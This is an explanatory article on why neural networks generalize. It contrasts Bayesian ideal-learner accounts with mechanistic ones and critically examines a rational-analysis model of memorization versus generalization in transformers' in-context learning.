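# Normative and Mechanistic Explanations of Neural Network Generalization

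## Generalization, Bayesian learning and two ways to explain a network

In machine learning, generalization is performance on inputs that were not in the training data. A program that labels photographs generalizes if it labels new photographs correctly. Neural networks often generalize well, although they could have matched their training data in many ways that fail on new inputs. Researchers explain this success in two ways. A normative account treats the network as close to an ideal learner and derives its behaviour from what such a learner would do, given the data, the goal and stated constraints. In the leading version, the ideal learner is Bayesian. It weighs hypotheses by their probability and starts out favouring simple ones. A mechanistic account explains behaviour by the network's internal parts and the training process that forms them.

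### How a network learns

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) lists four ingredients of any deep learning system: an architecture, which fixes the form of the function; a dataset; an objective; and a learning rule. The objective is usually a loss, a number that grows as the network's outputs get worse. For a photograph of a dog, the loss is high if the network assigns a low probability to the label "dog".

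The usual learning rule is gradient descent. Training starts from random weights. At each step a computer works out how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and then shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it:

θ(new) = θ(old) − η ∇L(θ(old))

Here θ stands for the weights, L for the loss, ∇L for its slope (the gradient) and η for the step size. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the common variant, estimates the gradient at each step from a small random batch of examples. Simon and colleagues stress that nothing in this process is hidden, since an experimenter can record every weight and every gradient. The process is hard to understand because the interactions are complex.

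The rule refers only to the loss on the training data, so good performance on other inputs needs further explanation.

### The random-label experiment

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) gave the best-known demonstration of the difficulty in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes such as dogs, ships and airplanes. They copied the training set and replaced each true label in the copy with a random one, so a picture of a dog might be labeled "airplane". Then they trained the same networks on both versions with the same settings.

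One of these networks, a small version of the image classifier Inception with about 1.65 million weights, reached 100% accuracy on the training set with either true or random labels. On test photographs, it scored 85.75% after training on true labels and 9.78% after training on random ones, about what guessing among ten classes would give. Training on random labels took longer by only a small constant factor. On ImageNet, a larger collection with 1,000 categories, a bigger Inception network fitted 95.20% of more than a million random labels without any retuning of its settings. The networks could also fit labels attached to images of pure noise.

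This undercuts the standard explanation of generalization, which is based on capacity, the flexibility of the whole class of functions a learner can choose from. A straight line cannot pass through a hundred scattered points, so if a line fits a hundred points, the pattern is probably real. Theorems in statistical learning theory generalize this idea, showing that if the class has limited capacity and the sample is large enough, performance on the training data is close to performance on new data. They give no such guarantee for a network that can fit any labels.

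Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, point out that the random-label experiment also rules out a second version of the capacity explanation, in which the architecture can express a vast range of functions but gradient descent only ever reaches a small part of it. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, call the size of this reachable part the effective capacity. If the effective capacity were small, the networks would have failed to fit random labels during training, and they did not.

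Explicit devices against overfitting do not explain why the networks generalize either. The small Inception network scored 85.75% on the test photographs without weight decay (a penalty on large weights) or random cropping of the training images, and 89.05% with both, so most of its accuracy did not depend on them. Zhang and colleagues also randomized only a fraction of the labels and raised that fraction step by step. The networks still fit the training set perfectly, while test error climbed steadily towards 90%, the level of guessing. So a single network can learn whatever regularity remains in the labels and memorize the rest.

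To explain generalization, we therefore have to identify which of the many functions that fit the data training finds, and why that function suits real photographs. A preference for some of these functions over others is called an inductive bias. Wilson (2025) argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that none of this required a new theory of generalization. In Wilson's view, a learner can use an arbitrarily flexible class of functions as long as it has a soft preference for simple ones, and a Gaussian process, a Bayesian method much older than deep learning, reproduces the CIFAR-10 pattern. This is a fair objection to the claim of novelty, but it doesn't explain where a network's preference comes from, since nobody writes one into the loss.

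### Bayes' rule and the price of complexity

Bayes' rule describes how a learner should revise the probabilities of hypotheses in the light of data:

P(h | D) = P(D | h) P(h) / P(D)

The prior P(h) is the probability of hypothesis h before seeing the data D. The likelihood P(D | h) is the probability of the data if h is true. The posterior P(h | D) is the probability of h after seeing the data, and P(D) is a constant that makes the posteriors add up to one.

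Suppose a coin is either fair, with prior probability 0.8, or biased to land heads nine times in ten, with prior probability 0.2. It lands heads three times in a row. The likelihood of this is 0.125 for the fair coin and 0.729 for the biased one. Multiplying by the priors gives 0.100 and 0.146, and rescaling these to add up to one gives posteriors of about 0.41 and 0.59. A Bayesian learner predicts the next toss by averaging the predictions of both hypotheses, weighted by their posteriors, rather than using only the more likely one. This average, called the posterior predictive, gives heads a probability of 0.41 × 0.5 + 0.59 × 0.9, or about 0.74.

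The same rule applies to networks if the hypotheses are functions from inputs to labels. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) uses a likelihood of 1 for functions that label every training example correctly and 0 for all others. All the functions that fit the data then have the same likelihood, so Zhang's puzzle becomes a question about the prior, which alone determines how probable each of these functions is relative to the others.

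One candidate is a prior that favours simplicity, measured by Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity K of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have low complexity, because a one-line program prints them. A million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity near a million, because no program much shorter than the full list would produce them. The corresponding prior gives each hypothesis a probability proportional to 2^(−K), so each additional bit halves the probability, and ten additional bits reduce it by a factor of about a thousand.

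The CIFAR-10 training set used in the random-label experiment has 50,000 photographs, and recording a random choice among ten labels takes about 3.3 bits. Any function that fits the random labels must therefore contain roughly 166,000 bits of arbitrary information. If the true labels follow a rule that takes fewer bits than that, a learner with the 2^(−K) prior will favour the rule on true labels, and will memorize random ones because nothing shorter fits. Zhang and colleagues saw this pattern. However, the calculation is for an ideal learner and doesn't establish whether gradient descent behaves like one.

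No program can compute K in general, so researchers use the size of a compressed file instead. A compressed file and the program that unpacks it can together reproduce the original object, so their combined size is an upper limit on K. Wilson uses the file size of the stored network. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, run several lossless compressors on the code and data that define a prediction strategy and keep the smallest result. Like any description length, both figures have the weakness that they depend on the language of the description.

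### Why a network behaves as it does, and how

The distinction between normative and mechanistic explanation is older than deep learning. In *Vision*, David Marr (1982) illustrated it with a supermarket cash register. The register adds prices rather than, say, multiplying them because of what people expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The total should stay the same if the customer reorders the goods or pays for them in two piles. Returning an item should cancel its price. Together these conditions define addition, so addition is the right operation whatever the machine is made of.

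How the register adds is a separate question. It represents prices in some notation, usually decimal digits, and follows a procedure, adding the digits from right to left and carrying when a sum exceeds nine. The register does this with wires and transistors, but a child could follow the same procedure with a pencil. Marr called these three levels the computational theory, the representation and algorithm, and the hardware implementation, and held that they constrain one another only loosely.

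Normative and mechanistic explanations are each useful for questions the other handles badly. To predict the total for a basket nobody has bought before, we only need to know that the cash register adds. But if the register goes wrong whenever a carry reaches the fourth digit, a theory of fair billing won't explain the fault, and we need to know how the register does addition. Marr made a related point about perception. Different algorithms for the same task tend to fail in very different ways near the limits of their performance, so errors are good evidence about which algorithm is being used.

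The psychologist John Anderson turned the first kind of question into a research method called rational analysis. In *Is human cognition adaptive?* (1991), he asked whether we can predict the output of human cognition by assuming that it is an optimal response to the demands of the environment. The investigator specifies the system's goal, models the environment, assumes as little as possible about computational limits, derives the best behaviour and compares it with what people do. If the predictions fail, the investigator revises the assumptions. For example, a rational analysis of memory uses how often and how recently items come up in a person's surroundings to predict which memories should be easy to retrieve. In *Ten years of the rational analysis of cognition*, Chater and Oaksford contrast this approach with the view that the mind is an arbitrary collection of mechanisms with arbitrary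 limits. Cognitive scientists still dispute how much such models explain, partly because a theorist who can revise the assumed goal and environment can fit a wide range of behaviour.

Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) apply Marr's scheme to AI in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*. Comparing a network with an ideal Bayesian solution belongs at the computational level, while studying its circuits, groups of components that together carry out an identifiable computation, belongs at the implementation level. Wurgaft and colleagues similarly separate the question of why a network learns its strategies from the questions of what those strategies are, when they appear and how the network implements them.

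A cash register differs from a network in that its designer understood addition and built a machine to do it, whereas a network's circuits come out of gradient descent, which only follows the local slope of the loss. A mechanistic account of a network must therefore describe the finished parts and show how training produced them. Simon and colleagues compare the study of the parts to biology and the study of training dynamics to physics. The normative account must also give a reason to expect gradient descent to end up anywhere near the ideal.

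### Three claims behind the word "Bayesian"

Much of the evidence concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer reads a sequence of tokens (words, parts of words or other symbols) and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its calculation at each position can draw on every earlier position. During training, the loss is high when the transformer assigned a low probability to the token that came next.

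Transformers trained in this way can do in-context learning, which means they use examples in the input to improve their predictions without any change to their weights. For example, if a prompt gives a few English words with their French translations and then one more English word, a language model may translate that word into French, even though the prompt never describes the task. Something like learning therefore happens both during training and within the context, and the claim that "networks are Bayesian" can refer to either or both.

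Calling neural network learning Bayesian may mean that training selects functions roughly in proportion to their posterior probability. Mingard and colleagues defend this claim. Their prior is the probability that a network with random weights computes a given function, and their posterior is that prior restricted to functions that fit the training set. For several architectures and datasets, they found that the probability that SGD finds a function correlates closely with its posterior probability. The claim makes sense even for an image classifier that has no context to learn from.

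It may instead mean that a trained network, with its weights fixed, updates on its context as Bayes' rule requires. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) propose that a language model infers a hidden concept shared by the examples in a prompt and predicts accordingly. We should expect something like this if each training sequence is generated by picking a task at random and then sampling tokens from that task. The predictions with the lowest average loss are the true probabilities of the next token given the earlier ones, which for such data are the posterior predictive probabilities. A network trained well enough on this data would therefore make Bayesian predictions, even if gradient descent itself did not resemble any kind of Bayesian inference. According to *Learning Source Structure* (2026), the transformer must learn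 the family of possible sources and the prior over them during training, then infer the particular source from the context.

Wurgaft and colleagues make the most ambitious claim, that both hold at once in a hierarchy. They argue that training shifts probability between prediction strategies, each of which is itself a Bayesian predictor with its own prior over tasks. The trained network's output is then the average of the strategies' predictions, weighted by their probabilities.

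| Claim | What the probabilities apply to | Source of the prior | What serves as data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training selects functions roughly as a posterior would | Functions the network can compute | Random weights before training | The training set |
| A trained network updates on its context | Tasks that could have produced the context | Learned in training | The tokens in the context |
| Both hold, in a hierarchy | Strategies, and tasks within each strategy | A preference for simple strategies; each strategy's own prior over tasks | The training set for strategies; the context for tasks |

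Evidence for one of these claims is not automatically evidence for another, and confusing them has led to disputes that are partly about terminology. For example, some transformers trained on a limited set of tasks make predictions suited to the whole range of tasks from which that set was drawn. Researchers agree about this behaviour but judge it against different priors. Some have called it non-Bayesian because a Bayesian learner whose prior covered only the training tasks would predict better on those tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues answer that the same behaviour can be optimal for a learner that also has a prior favouring simple strategies.

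## The normative account: how the ideal-learner model is built

Wurgaft and colleagues built their ideal-learner model to explain two findings about in-context learning that other groups published in 2023. First, transformers trained on enough different tasks can solve new tasks from the same family, even though memorizing the training tasks would give them a lower training loss. Second, transformers that have learned a general way of using their context can lose it if training continues.

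### The task-diversity threshold

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on linear regression. Each task is a vector w of eight hidden numbers. The transformer receives a series of up to 16 examples, each with an input x, also eight numbers, and a target y. The target is the sum of each entry of x times the matching entry of w, plus random noise. The transformer has to predict each target from its input and the examples before it, so it needs to infer something about w from those examples.

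Before training, the experimenters drew a fixed set of D tasks from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution and built each training sequence from one of them. The number D is the task diversity. After training, they tested the network on fresh examples of the training tasks and on new tasks from the same distribution.

Linear regression is convenient because an experimenter can calculate the best possible predictor exactly. If the only possible tasks are the D training tasks, the best predictor uses an average of the D task vectors, weighted by how well each fits the examples so far. If tasks can come from anywhere in the Gaussian distribution, the best predictor is ridge regression, a form of least-squares fitting that shrinks the estimated coefficients towards zero. Both predictors are Bayesian, but they use different priors over tasks.

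The main network had eight layers and trained for 500,000 steps on batches of 256 sequences, or 128 million sequences. With D up to about 64, its errors on the training tasks closely matched those of the D-task predictor, and it did much worse than ridge regression on new tasks. With more tasks it moved towards ridge regression, and at a large but finite D it came close to the best possible performance on new tasks. Its loss on the training tasks was then higher than the D-task predictor's, which is puzzling because a lower loss was achievable.

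To locate the change, Raventós and colleagues held the number of tasks, D, fixed and gave the network more sequences per task. The extra data moved its predictions towards the D-task predictor when D was below a threshold, and towards ridge regression when D was above it. The threshold lay between 2^14 and 2^15 tasks (16,384 and 32,768), whether the extra data came from larger batches or longer training. For a smaller network with four layers, the threshold was about 2^11.5 tasks, or 2,900. Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold, while more layers or wider embeddings raised it.

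With up to 2^10 tasks, the small network first approached ridge regression during training and then moved away, and the step of closest approach grew roughly as D^0.47. With more tasks than that, it was still getting closer when training ended at two million steps. Raventós and colleagues took this break as a sign that learning is fundamentally different on the two sides of the threshold. In Wurgaft's model, learning is a single process that takes longer at high task diversity.

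### Transience

The other finding came from much longer training runs. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) used 1,600 characters from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets, with 20 drawings of each. A training sequence contains eight labelled drawings and then a ninth, the query, whose label the network must predict. Three of the eight show the same character as the query and three show one other character, so copying the most frequent label is not enough.

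Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could succeed in two ways. It could find a matching drawing in the context and copy its label (in-context learning), or it could store the labels of all 1,600 characters in its weights and ignore the context (in-weights learning).

The experimenters tested in-context learning and in-weights learning separately. For in-context learning, they relabelled two characters as 0 and 1 at random in each sequence, so stored labels were useless and the model could score above 50% only by copying labels from the context. For in-weights learning, no drawing in the context matched the query, so the model had to rely on stored labels.

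Earlier work with the same settings stopped at 500,000 steps, when in-context learning still looked stable. Singh and colleagues ran most of their networks for up to 50 million steps. Accuracy on the relabelling test rose, peaked and then declined, while accuracy on the stored-label test slowly increased and the training loss kept falling. This happened even though copying was enough to solve every training sequence.

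Making the network deeper had no consistent effect on the decline. Increasing the number of characters to 12,800 by adding rotated and flipped drawings raised the peak and slowed the decline. A penalty on large weights seemed to prevent the decline, at least up to a point. The final strategy may be less simple than stored labels, since *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) found that networks on a similar task end up combining in-weights and in-context learning.

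### The memorizing and generalizing predictors

Wurgaft and colleagues studied both phenomena in three settings, each with a fixed set of D training tasks drawn from a larger distribution. They defined two Bayesian predictors for each setting. The memorizing predictor, M, has a prior over only the D training tasks, while the generalizing predictor, G, has the whole distribution as its prior.

| Setting | A task | What M does | What G does |
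|---|---|---|---|
| Balls and urns | An urn with fixed proportions of each colour | Averages the training urns, weighted by how well they fit the draws so far | Counts each colour in the draws so far and adds one to each count |
| Linear regression | A vector w that links inputs to targets | Averages the training vectors, weighted by how well they fit the examples so far | Ridge regression |
| Classification | An item with a fixed label, 0 or 1 | Compares the query with a stored list of training items | Compares the query with the items in the context and copies the labels of close matches |

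Balls and urns is the easiest task to work through by hand. Suppose the balls come in two colours and there are only two training urns, one with 90% red balls and the other with 30%. The context is ten draws with replacement, six of them red.

The first urn would produce this series with probability 0.9^6 × 0.1^4, or about 0.000053, and the second with probability 0.3^6 × 0.7^4, or about 0.000175. If both urns were equally common in training, M's posteriors are 0.23 and 0.77, so it gives red on the next draw a probability of 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.3, or about 0.44.

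G starts from a prior under which every proportion of red is equally likely. The posterior predictive for this prior has a simple form, known since Laplace. It adds one to the count of each colour and divides by the number of draws plus the number of colours, which gives (6 + 1)/(10 + 2), or about 0.58. (The appendix of the Wurgaft paper prints the denominator as the number of draws alone. This looks like a slip, since the probabilities would then add up to more than one.)

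The two predictors can differ far more in regression. Suppose a one-dimensional version has training slopes of 2 and −1 and a noise variance of 0.25, and the context holds a single example with x = 1 and y = 1. A slope of 2 misses the target by 1 and a slope of −1 misses it by 2, so M puts over 99% of its weight on the slope of 2 and estimates 1.99. Ridge regression gives xy/(x² + 0.25) = 0.8. If the task is one of the two from training, M has almost identified it from one example. If it is a new task, M's estimate will stay between −1 and 2 however many examples it gets.

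In the classification setting, a simplified relative of the Omniglot experiment, every appearance of an item carries fresh random noise. M compares the noisy query with a clean stored copy of each item, while G compares it with noisy copies in the context. M therefore has a lower loss, even though the context always contains a match. The different drawings of one character probably had a similar effect in the experiments of Singh and colleagues, because matching two drawings is less certain than recognizing a character the network has seen many times. If copying always gave exactly the right probabilities, M would have no advantage and Wurgaft's model would predict no transience.

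In the urn and regression settings, M is by construction the best possible predictor on the training tasks, but it has to store all D of them, while G stores none. M's loss is much lower than G's when there are few training tasks, but with thousands of urns, some training urn lies close to almost any mixture of colours, so M and G make nearly the same predictions.

### How fast the evidence accumulates

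The model follows Anderson's procedure for rational analysis. The goal is to predict the next element of a sequence, the environment is the mixture of D tasks, and two assumptions describe the computational limits of the network. The learner's hypotheses are M and G themselves, so training consists of revising the probability of each. Bayes' rule in logarithms gives, for either predictor Q,

log P(Q | training data) = log P(training data | Q) + log P(Q) + constant

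Subtracting the equation for G from the equation for M removes the constant and leaves the log-odds, which Wurgaft and colleagues write as η:

η = log [P(M | training data) / P(G | training data)]

When η is zero, M and G are equally probable. Positive values favour M.

The first part of η depends on how well each predictor fits the data. Loss in these settings is essentially the negative logarithm of the probability that a predictor gave to what came next, so a predictor with an average loss of L_Q gives N training examples a total log-probability of −N × L_Q. M's average loss is lower than G's by ΔL = L_G − L_M, so for an ideal learner the N examples would favour M by N × ΔL.

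Networks learn more slowly than this. The first assumption is that their loss falls as a power law, a pattern that researchers have measured in many kinds of network:

L(N) ≈ L(∞) + A/N^α

Here N is the number of training steps, L(∞) is the level the loss would eventually reach, and A and α are constants. With α = 0.5, a network must train four times as long to halve its remaining excess loss. Wurgaft and colleagues convert this into an effective sample size, the number of examples that an ideal learner would have needed to get as far:

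N_eff = (A/L_Q) × (1/1^α + 1/2^α + … + 1/N^α) ≈ γ N^(1−α)

For α between 0 and 1, the sum in brackets is close to N^(1−α)/(1−α), and γ combines the factors that do not depend on N. Replacing N with N_eff makes the evidence for M grow as γ N^(1−α) ΔL. With α = 0.5 and γ = 1, 10,000 steps count as 100 examples, and 100,000 steps count as only about 316.

This derivation is less rigorous than its notation suggests. The numerator of N_eff sums the excess loss remaining at each step. The paper describes it as the loss reduced over N updates, but that reduction levels off as training continues, whereas the sum keeps growing. One can defend the sum as a rule that counts each step in proportion to how much the network still had to learn, but that rule is an additional assumption and does not follow from the power law.

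The constant γ is a more serious problem because it contains L_Q, the loss of a particular predictor, and M and G have different losses. If we took the formula literally, each predictor would have its own γ. The total loss of M would be N_eff × L_M, where L_M cancels the L_M in the denominator of γ, and L_G would cancel in the same way for G. Both predictors would then have the same total loss, A N^(1−α)/(1−α), so no amount of training data could favour M over G.

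The model works only if M and G share a single γ. Wurgaft and colleagues treat γ as a constant and estimate it by fitting the model to trained transformers. They also use one γ across a set of training runs with different D, although the loss of M rises as D grows. This may cause little error if the losses vary only moderately. Still, it makes the form γ N^(1−α) ΔL best read as a reasonable guess about how evidence accumulates, to be judged by its fit to trained networks.

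### The prior against complicated predictors

The second part of η is the prior. In the appendix, this starts out as the total probability that the architecture and training procedure give to all the weight settings that compute Q. Nobody knows how to calculate this for M or G in a transformer, so the second assumption takes its place. It is a simplicity bias of the form

P(Q) ∝ 2^(−K_Q^β)

where K_Q is the predictor's Kolmogorov complexity in bits, estimated from the compressed size of its code and data. The data for M include a table of all D training tasks, so K_M grows with D, while K_G stays the same. Wurgaft and colleagues leave out the standard programming library that both predictors call, and they acknowledge that some of its operations may be much easier for a transformer to carry out than others.

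The exponent β is the third fitted constant, along with α and γ, and it has a large effect on the prior odds. Suppose that G compresses to 6,561 bits and M to 38,416 (invented sizes, chosen as fourth powers of 9 and 14). Under the plain 2^(−K) prior, the odds against M would be 2^31,855 to 1 before training, which no realistic amount of training could overcome. With β = 0.25, the complexities become 9 and 14, and the odds fall to 2^5 to 1, or 32 to 1.

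Wurgaft and colleagues justify β as a way to account for how hard a predictor is to implement in a transformer. They found that without β, the prior penalized complexity far more than real transformers do, and that wider networks needed a smaller β. A smaller penalty in larger networks also fits the finding that the diversity threshold rises with network size.

However, this prior lacks the theoretical backing of the 2^(−K) prior. Each extra bit of length roughly doubles the number of possible programs, but under the 2^(−K) prior it also halves the probability of each one, and with suitable coding the total stays finite. When β is below 1, the probability falls too slowly and the total is infinite. A learner can still use this prior to compare two hypotheses, but it couldn't consider every computable predictor, as the idealized learner of algorithmic information theory does.

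### Putting the two parts together

Combining the evidence and the prior gives the central equation of the model:

η(N, D) = γ N^(1−α) ΔL(D) − ΔK(D), where ΔK = log 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β)

The factor log 2, about 0.69, converts bits into the natural logarithms used for the loss. The sigmoid function, σ(η) = 1/(1 + e^(−η)), then turns the log-odds into a probability for M, and the model predicts that the transformer's output will be

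σ(η) × (prediction of M) + (1 − σ(η)) × (prediction of G)

Suppose, using invented values, that α = 0.5, γ = 1, ΔL = 0.02, and K_M^β − K_G^β is 5, the value used in the example above. The complexity term is then 0.69 × 5, or 3.47, and the loss term is 0.02 × √N.

| Training steps | Loss term | Complexity term | η | Weight on M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 3.47 | −1.47 | 0.19 |
| 30,000 | 3.46 | 3.47 | about 0 | 0.50 |
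| 100,000 | 6.32 | 3.47 | 2.86 | 0.95 |

At 10,000 steps the network should behave mostly like G, and at 100,000 almost entirely like M. Tests on new tasks would show good performance that later disappeared. This effect, called transience, occurs in the model without any change in the data or the training procedure, because the preference for the simpler predictor is fixed while the evidence for the better-fitting one grows until it outweighs that preference.

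If the complexity gap is twice as large, because M has a longer table of tasks to store, then at 100,000 steps η is 6.32 − 6.93 = −0.61, and the weight on M is only 0.35. Experimenters who stopped every run at 100,000 steps would find memorization at the lower diversity and generalization at the higher one. They would report a diversity threshold, but that threshold would depend on when they stopped.

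Setting η to zero gives the time at which the network should cross from G to M:

N* = [ΔK / (γ ΔL)]^(1/(1−α))

With α = 0.5 the exponent is 2, so doubling the complexity gap quadruples the crossover time, in this example from 30,000 steps to 120,000. Halving ΔL has the same effect. Adding tasks widens the complexity gap and reduces ΔL, so Wurgaft and colleagues predict that the crossover time grows faster than D.

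Most of this acceleration has to come from the shrinking difference in loss, ΔL. Because β is small, doubling the complexity gap in the example requires a table nearly four times as long. Complexity alone would therefore make the crossover time, N*, grow only about in proportion to the number of tasks. But as the training tasks fill the space of possible tasks, ΔL approaches zero and N* can become longer than anyone would ever train.

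The formula therefore implies that, with enough training, a network in Wurgaft's model crosses over to M at any finite D, as long as M has some advantage in loss. Raventós and colleagues had instead concluded that above the threshold they reported, further training only brings a network closer to ridge regression. The exponent of 0.47 in the regression experiment describes when a network came closest to ridge regression, which happens well before it crosses over to memorization, so the exponent is not evidence against faster-than-linear growth.

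The model does not explain that initial approach. With N = 0 in the example, the odds are 32 to 1 in favour of G, so an untrained network should already generalize almost perfectly, but it doesn't. Early in training, a transformer in the regression setting may only predict a constant. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore apply the model only from the point at which some mixture of M and G reproduces the transformer's outputs reasonably well. This restriction is sensible, but the model then assumes that training finds both predictors, and explains only how the balance between them shifts afterwards.

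### Evidence from the context

In the mixture formula, the weights on M and G depend on N and D, which describe training, and stay the same for every context. M and G each use the context to make their own predictions, but a fully Bayesian learner would also use the context to update the weights. Appendix D.2, which derives the mixture, calls the weight from training a "pretraining prior". Bayes' rule would multiply this prior by the probability that each predictor gave to the context so far, but the derivation omits that step.

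The ten draws from the urn have a probability of about 0.000114 under M, averaged over its two urns, and 0.000433 under G, so they favour G by a factor of about 3.8. A network with a weight of 0.95 on M after training should therefore lower it to 0.82. This barely matters for such a short series, since the probability of red only rises from 0.45 to 0.47.

The difference can be large in longer contexts. Suppose the network sees 100 draws and 60 of them are red, which is very unlikely for an urn with 90% or 30% red balls. M averages over those two urns and gives red a probability of 0.30, while G gives it 0.60. The draws are roughly 50 million times more likely under G than under M, so a fully Bayesian learner would predict 0.60 regardless of its training. With the fixed weight of 0.95 on M, the formula gives 0.32.

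Wurgaft and colleagues avoid the most serious form of this problem by fitting and testing the mixture on sequences from the training tasks, and they leave new tasks to future work. The missing evidence usually favours M on these tasks, but it can still be substantial. If ΔL is 0.02 per draw, as in the earlier example, a context of 128 draws adds 2.56 to the log-odds on average, as much as the first 16,000 steps of training.

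The fitted constants can absorb part of this, because evidence from the context is also proportional to ΔL, but they can't absorb the growth of that evidence along the sequence. On a training task, a learner that followed Bayes' rule throughout would rely more on M near the end of a long context than at the start, whereas the published formula gives M the same weight at every position. An experimenter could distinguish the two by estimating the weight on M separately at each position.

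## How well the ideal-learner model predicts trained transformers

Wurgaft and colleagues tested the ideal-learner model on small transformers trained from scratch on balls and urns, linear regression and classification. For each combination of setting, context length, task size and network width, they trained 11 networks, one at each task diversity D from 4 to 4,096 in powers of two. Most runs lasted 100,000 steps. For each combination, they compared the networks with the model at many points during training and mapped the results, with training steps N on one axis and D on the other. This produced 72 maps.

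The model has three adjustable constants. α and γ set how quickly evidence from training accumulates, and β sets how heavily the prior penalizes complexity. For each map, an optimizer found the three values that brought the model's mixture of M and G closest to the networks' predictions on 80% of the combinations of N and D. The other 20% served as a check. The losses and compressed sizes of M and G were calculated separately, so the optimizer could not adjust them, and the procedure never used the networks' weights.

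### What the scores measure

The average scores were high in all three settings.

| Setting | Match with the networks' predictions | Correlation between the model's weight on M and the networks' measured position |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | R² of 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Classification | Agreement of 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Balls and urns | Rank correlation of 0.97 | 0.99 |

R² is the share of the variation in the networks' numerical predictions that the model reproduces. Agreement is most naturally read as the share of queries on which the model and the network favour the same label, so with two possible labels a coin toss would score about 0.5. Rank correlation compares only the order of the predicted probabilities, so a model that put them in the same order as the network but was far too confident would still score 1.

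For balls and urns and for classification, the error maps use a baseline that always predicts the average over all possible tasks, which makes every colour or label equally likely. The ideal-learner model beats this baseline, but across much of a map M or G alone would too, because most networks are close to one of the two predictors. At high diversity, M and G also give almost the same predictions, so even a badly wrong weighting of the two would predict well.

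The last column of the table is a more specific test. Wurgaft and colleagues measured where each network stood between the two predictors by comparing its distances from them:

position = ½ × [1 + (distance from G − distance from M) / (distance between G and M)]

A network identical to G has position 0, and one identical to M has position 1. If M and G are 10 units apart and a network is 8 units from G and 2 from M, its position is 0.8. The model's weight on M followed this position closely, although the optimizer fitted the weight to predictions rather than positions. The two measures are not fully independent, because the weight that best reproduces a network's predictions will usually be near its position. A position of 0.5 can also be misleading, because any network equally far from M and G has it, including one that resembles neither.

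The held-out conditions make the test little harder because they come from the same maps as the fitted ones, and a network changes little between neighbouring points in training. Overfitting was never a serious risk, with three constants and hundreds of conditions per map. The scores are best read as measures of fit, and they show that the formula has nearly the right shape over the ranges of N and D in the experiments. Fitting it to the early part of training, or to the lower diversities, and predicting the rest would test whether it extrapolates.

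### Three constants instead of nine hundred

The ideal-learner model uses only three constants, far fewer than an earlier method would need. Park and colleagues, in the 2024 paper *Competition dynamics shape algorithmic phases of in-context learning*, had already described transformers as mixtures of idealized predictors, but their method fits the mixture weights separately for every combination of N and D. Wurgaft and colleagues calculate that this method would have needed over 900 parameters for many of their maps. Weights fitted this way also give no prediction for a new combination.

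Fitting the data with so few constants is good evidence that the balance between M and G varies with N and D in an orderly way, but weaker evidence for the ideal-learner theory in particular. A mixture with a separate weight for every condition is the most flexible possible, so it sets the limit on how well any mixture of M and G can fit and is not really a rival theory. A more demanding test would compare the ideal-learner model with another simple formula, such as an S-shaped function of log N and log D with three constants of its own.

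Such a formula might do well because β makes the model very flexible. M's table of training tasks consists of random numbers, which hardly compress, so K_M grows almost in proportion to D once the table is much larger than the code. Raising K_M to a fitted power therefore makes the complexity penalty roughly an adjustable power of D. Other complexity measures that grow with the number of tasks would give a similar curve.

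Ablations, tests that remove one component at a time, show that the formula needs all three constants. Without α, M took over far too quickly, and removing β or γ also made the fit worse. But every version used compressed size to measure complexity, so these tests do not settle whether that is the right measure.

Networks with wider hidden layers memorized more, and the fitted value of β fell roughly exponentially with width. The main experiments covered only three widths (32, 256 and 512 units), which is enough to establish a decrease but not its exact form. The theory also has no rule for deriving β from width. Fitting such a rule to some widths and using it to predict the map for another would make the pattern a real test of the model.

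### New predictions

Wurgaft and colleagues also derived three predictions from the formula. One is that, on the path from G to M at a fixed task diversity, the weight on M should follow an S-shaped logistic curve in N^(1−α), because the log-odds η rise linearly with that quantity. They fitted a separate logistic curve to each training run, and the curves matched the networks' positions very closely.

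However, each curve was fitted with its own height, steepness and midpoint. The theory fixes the final height at 1, because evidence for M never stops growing, but some of the fitted heights were different. The result supports a gradual S-shaped transition that slows down as training goes on, but does not confirm the particular curve the theory predicts.

A related prediction is that behaviour changes fastest where M and G are equally probable. As evidence, Wurgaft and colleagues report that the second derivative of the networks' position is largest at that boundary. They calculated it from fitted logistic curves rather than the raw measurements, and every logistic curve is steepest at its midpoint, so the result was nearly guaranteed. The second derivative is also the wrong quantity, because it measures how quickly the slope changes. For a logistic curve, it is zero at the midpoint and largest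 a little way to either side.

The prediction about the time to transience is the most informative, because it compares different training runs. The model predicts that the number of steps before a network crosses from G to M grows faster than D. Wurgaft and colleagues tested this on the balls and urns task, training for 100,000 steps with up to 128 urns, two million with 256 and ten million with 512.

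As the model predicted, the crossover time grew faster than in proportion to D, a trend that no single run could show. The formula matched the crossover times well until the last two, where the networks approached M more slowly than predicted. These crossovers came from the longest runs, which matter most for a theory of eventual memorization.

### Does more training eventually reverse generalization?

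Raventós and colleagues had concluded that above a threshold of task diversity, a network only gets closer to G as training continues. Wurgaft and colleagues argue that this is wrong, citing regression networks with 256 and 512 training tasks that still generalized after 100,000 steps. These networks moved closer to both predictors during training, but they approached M faster, so their position between the two shifted towards M.

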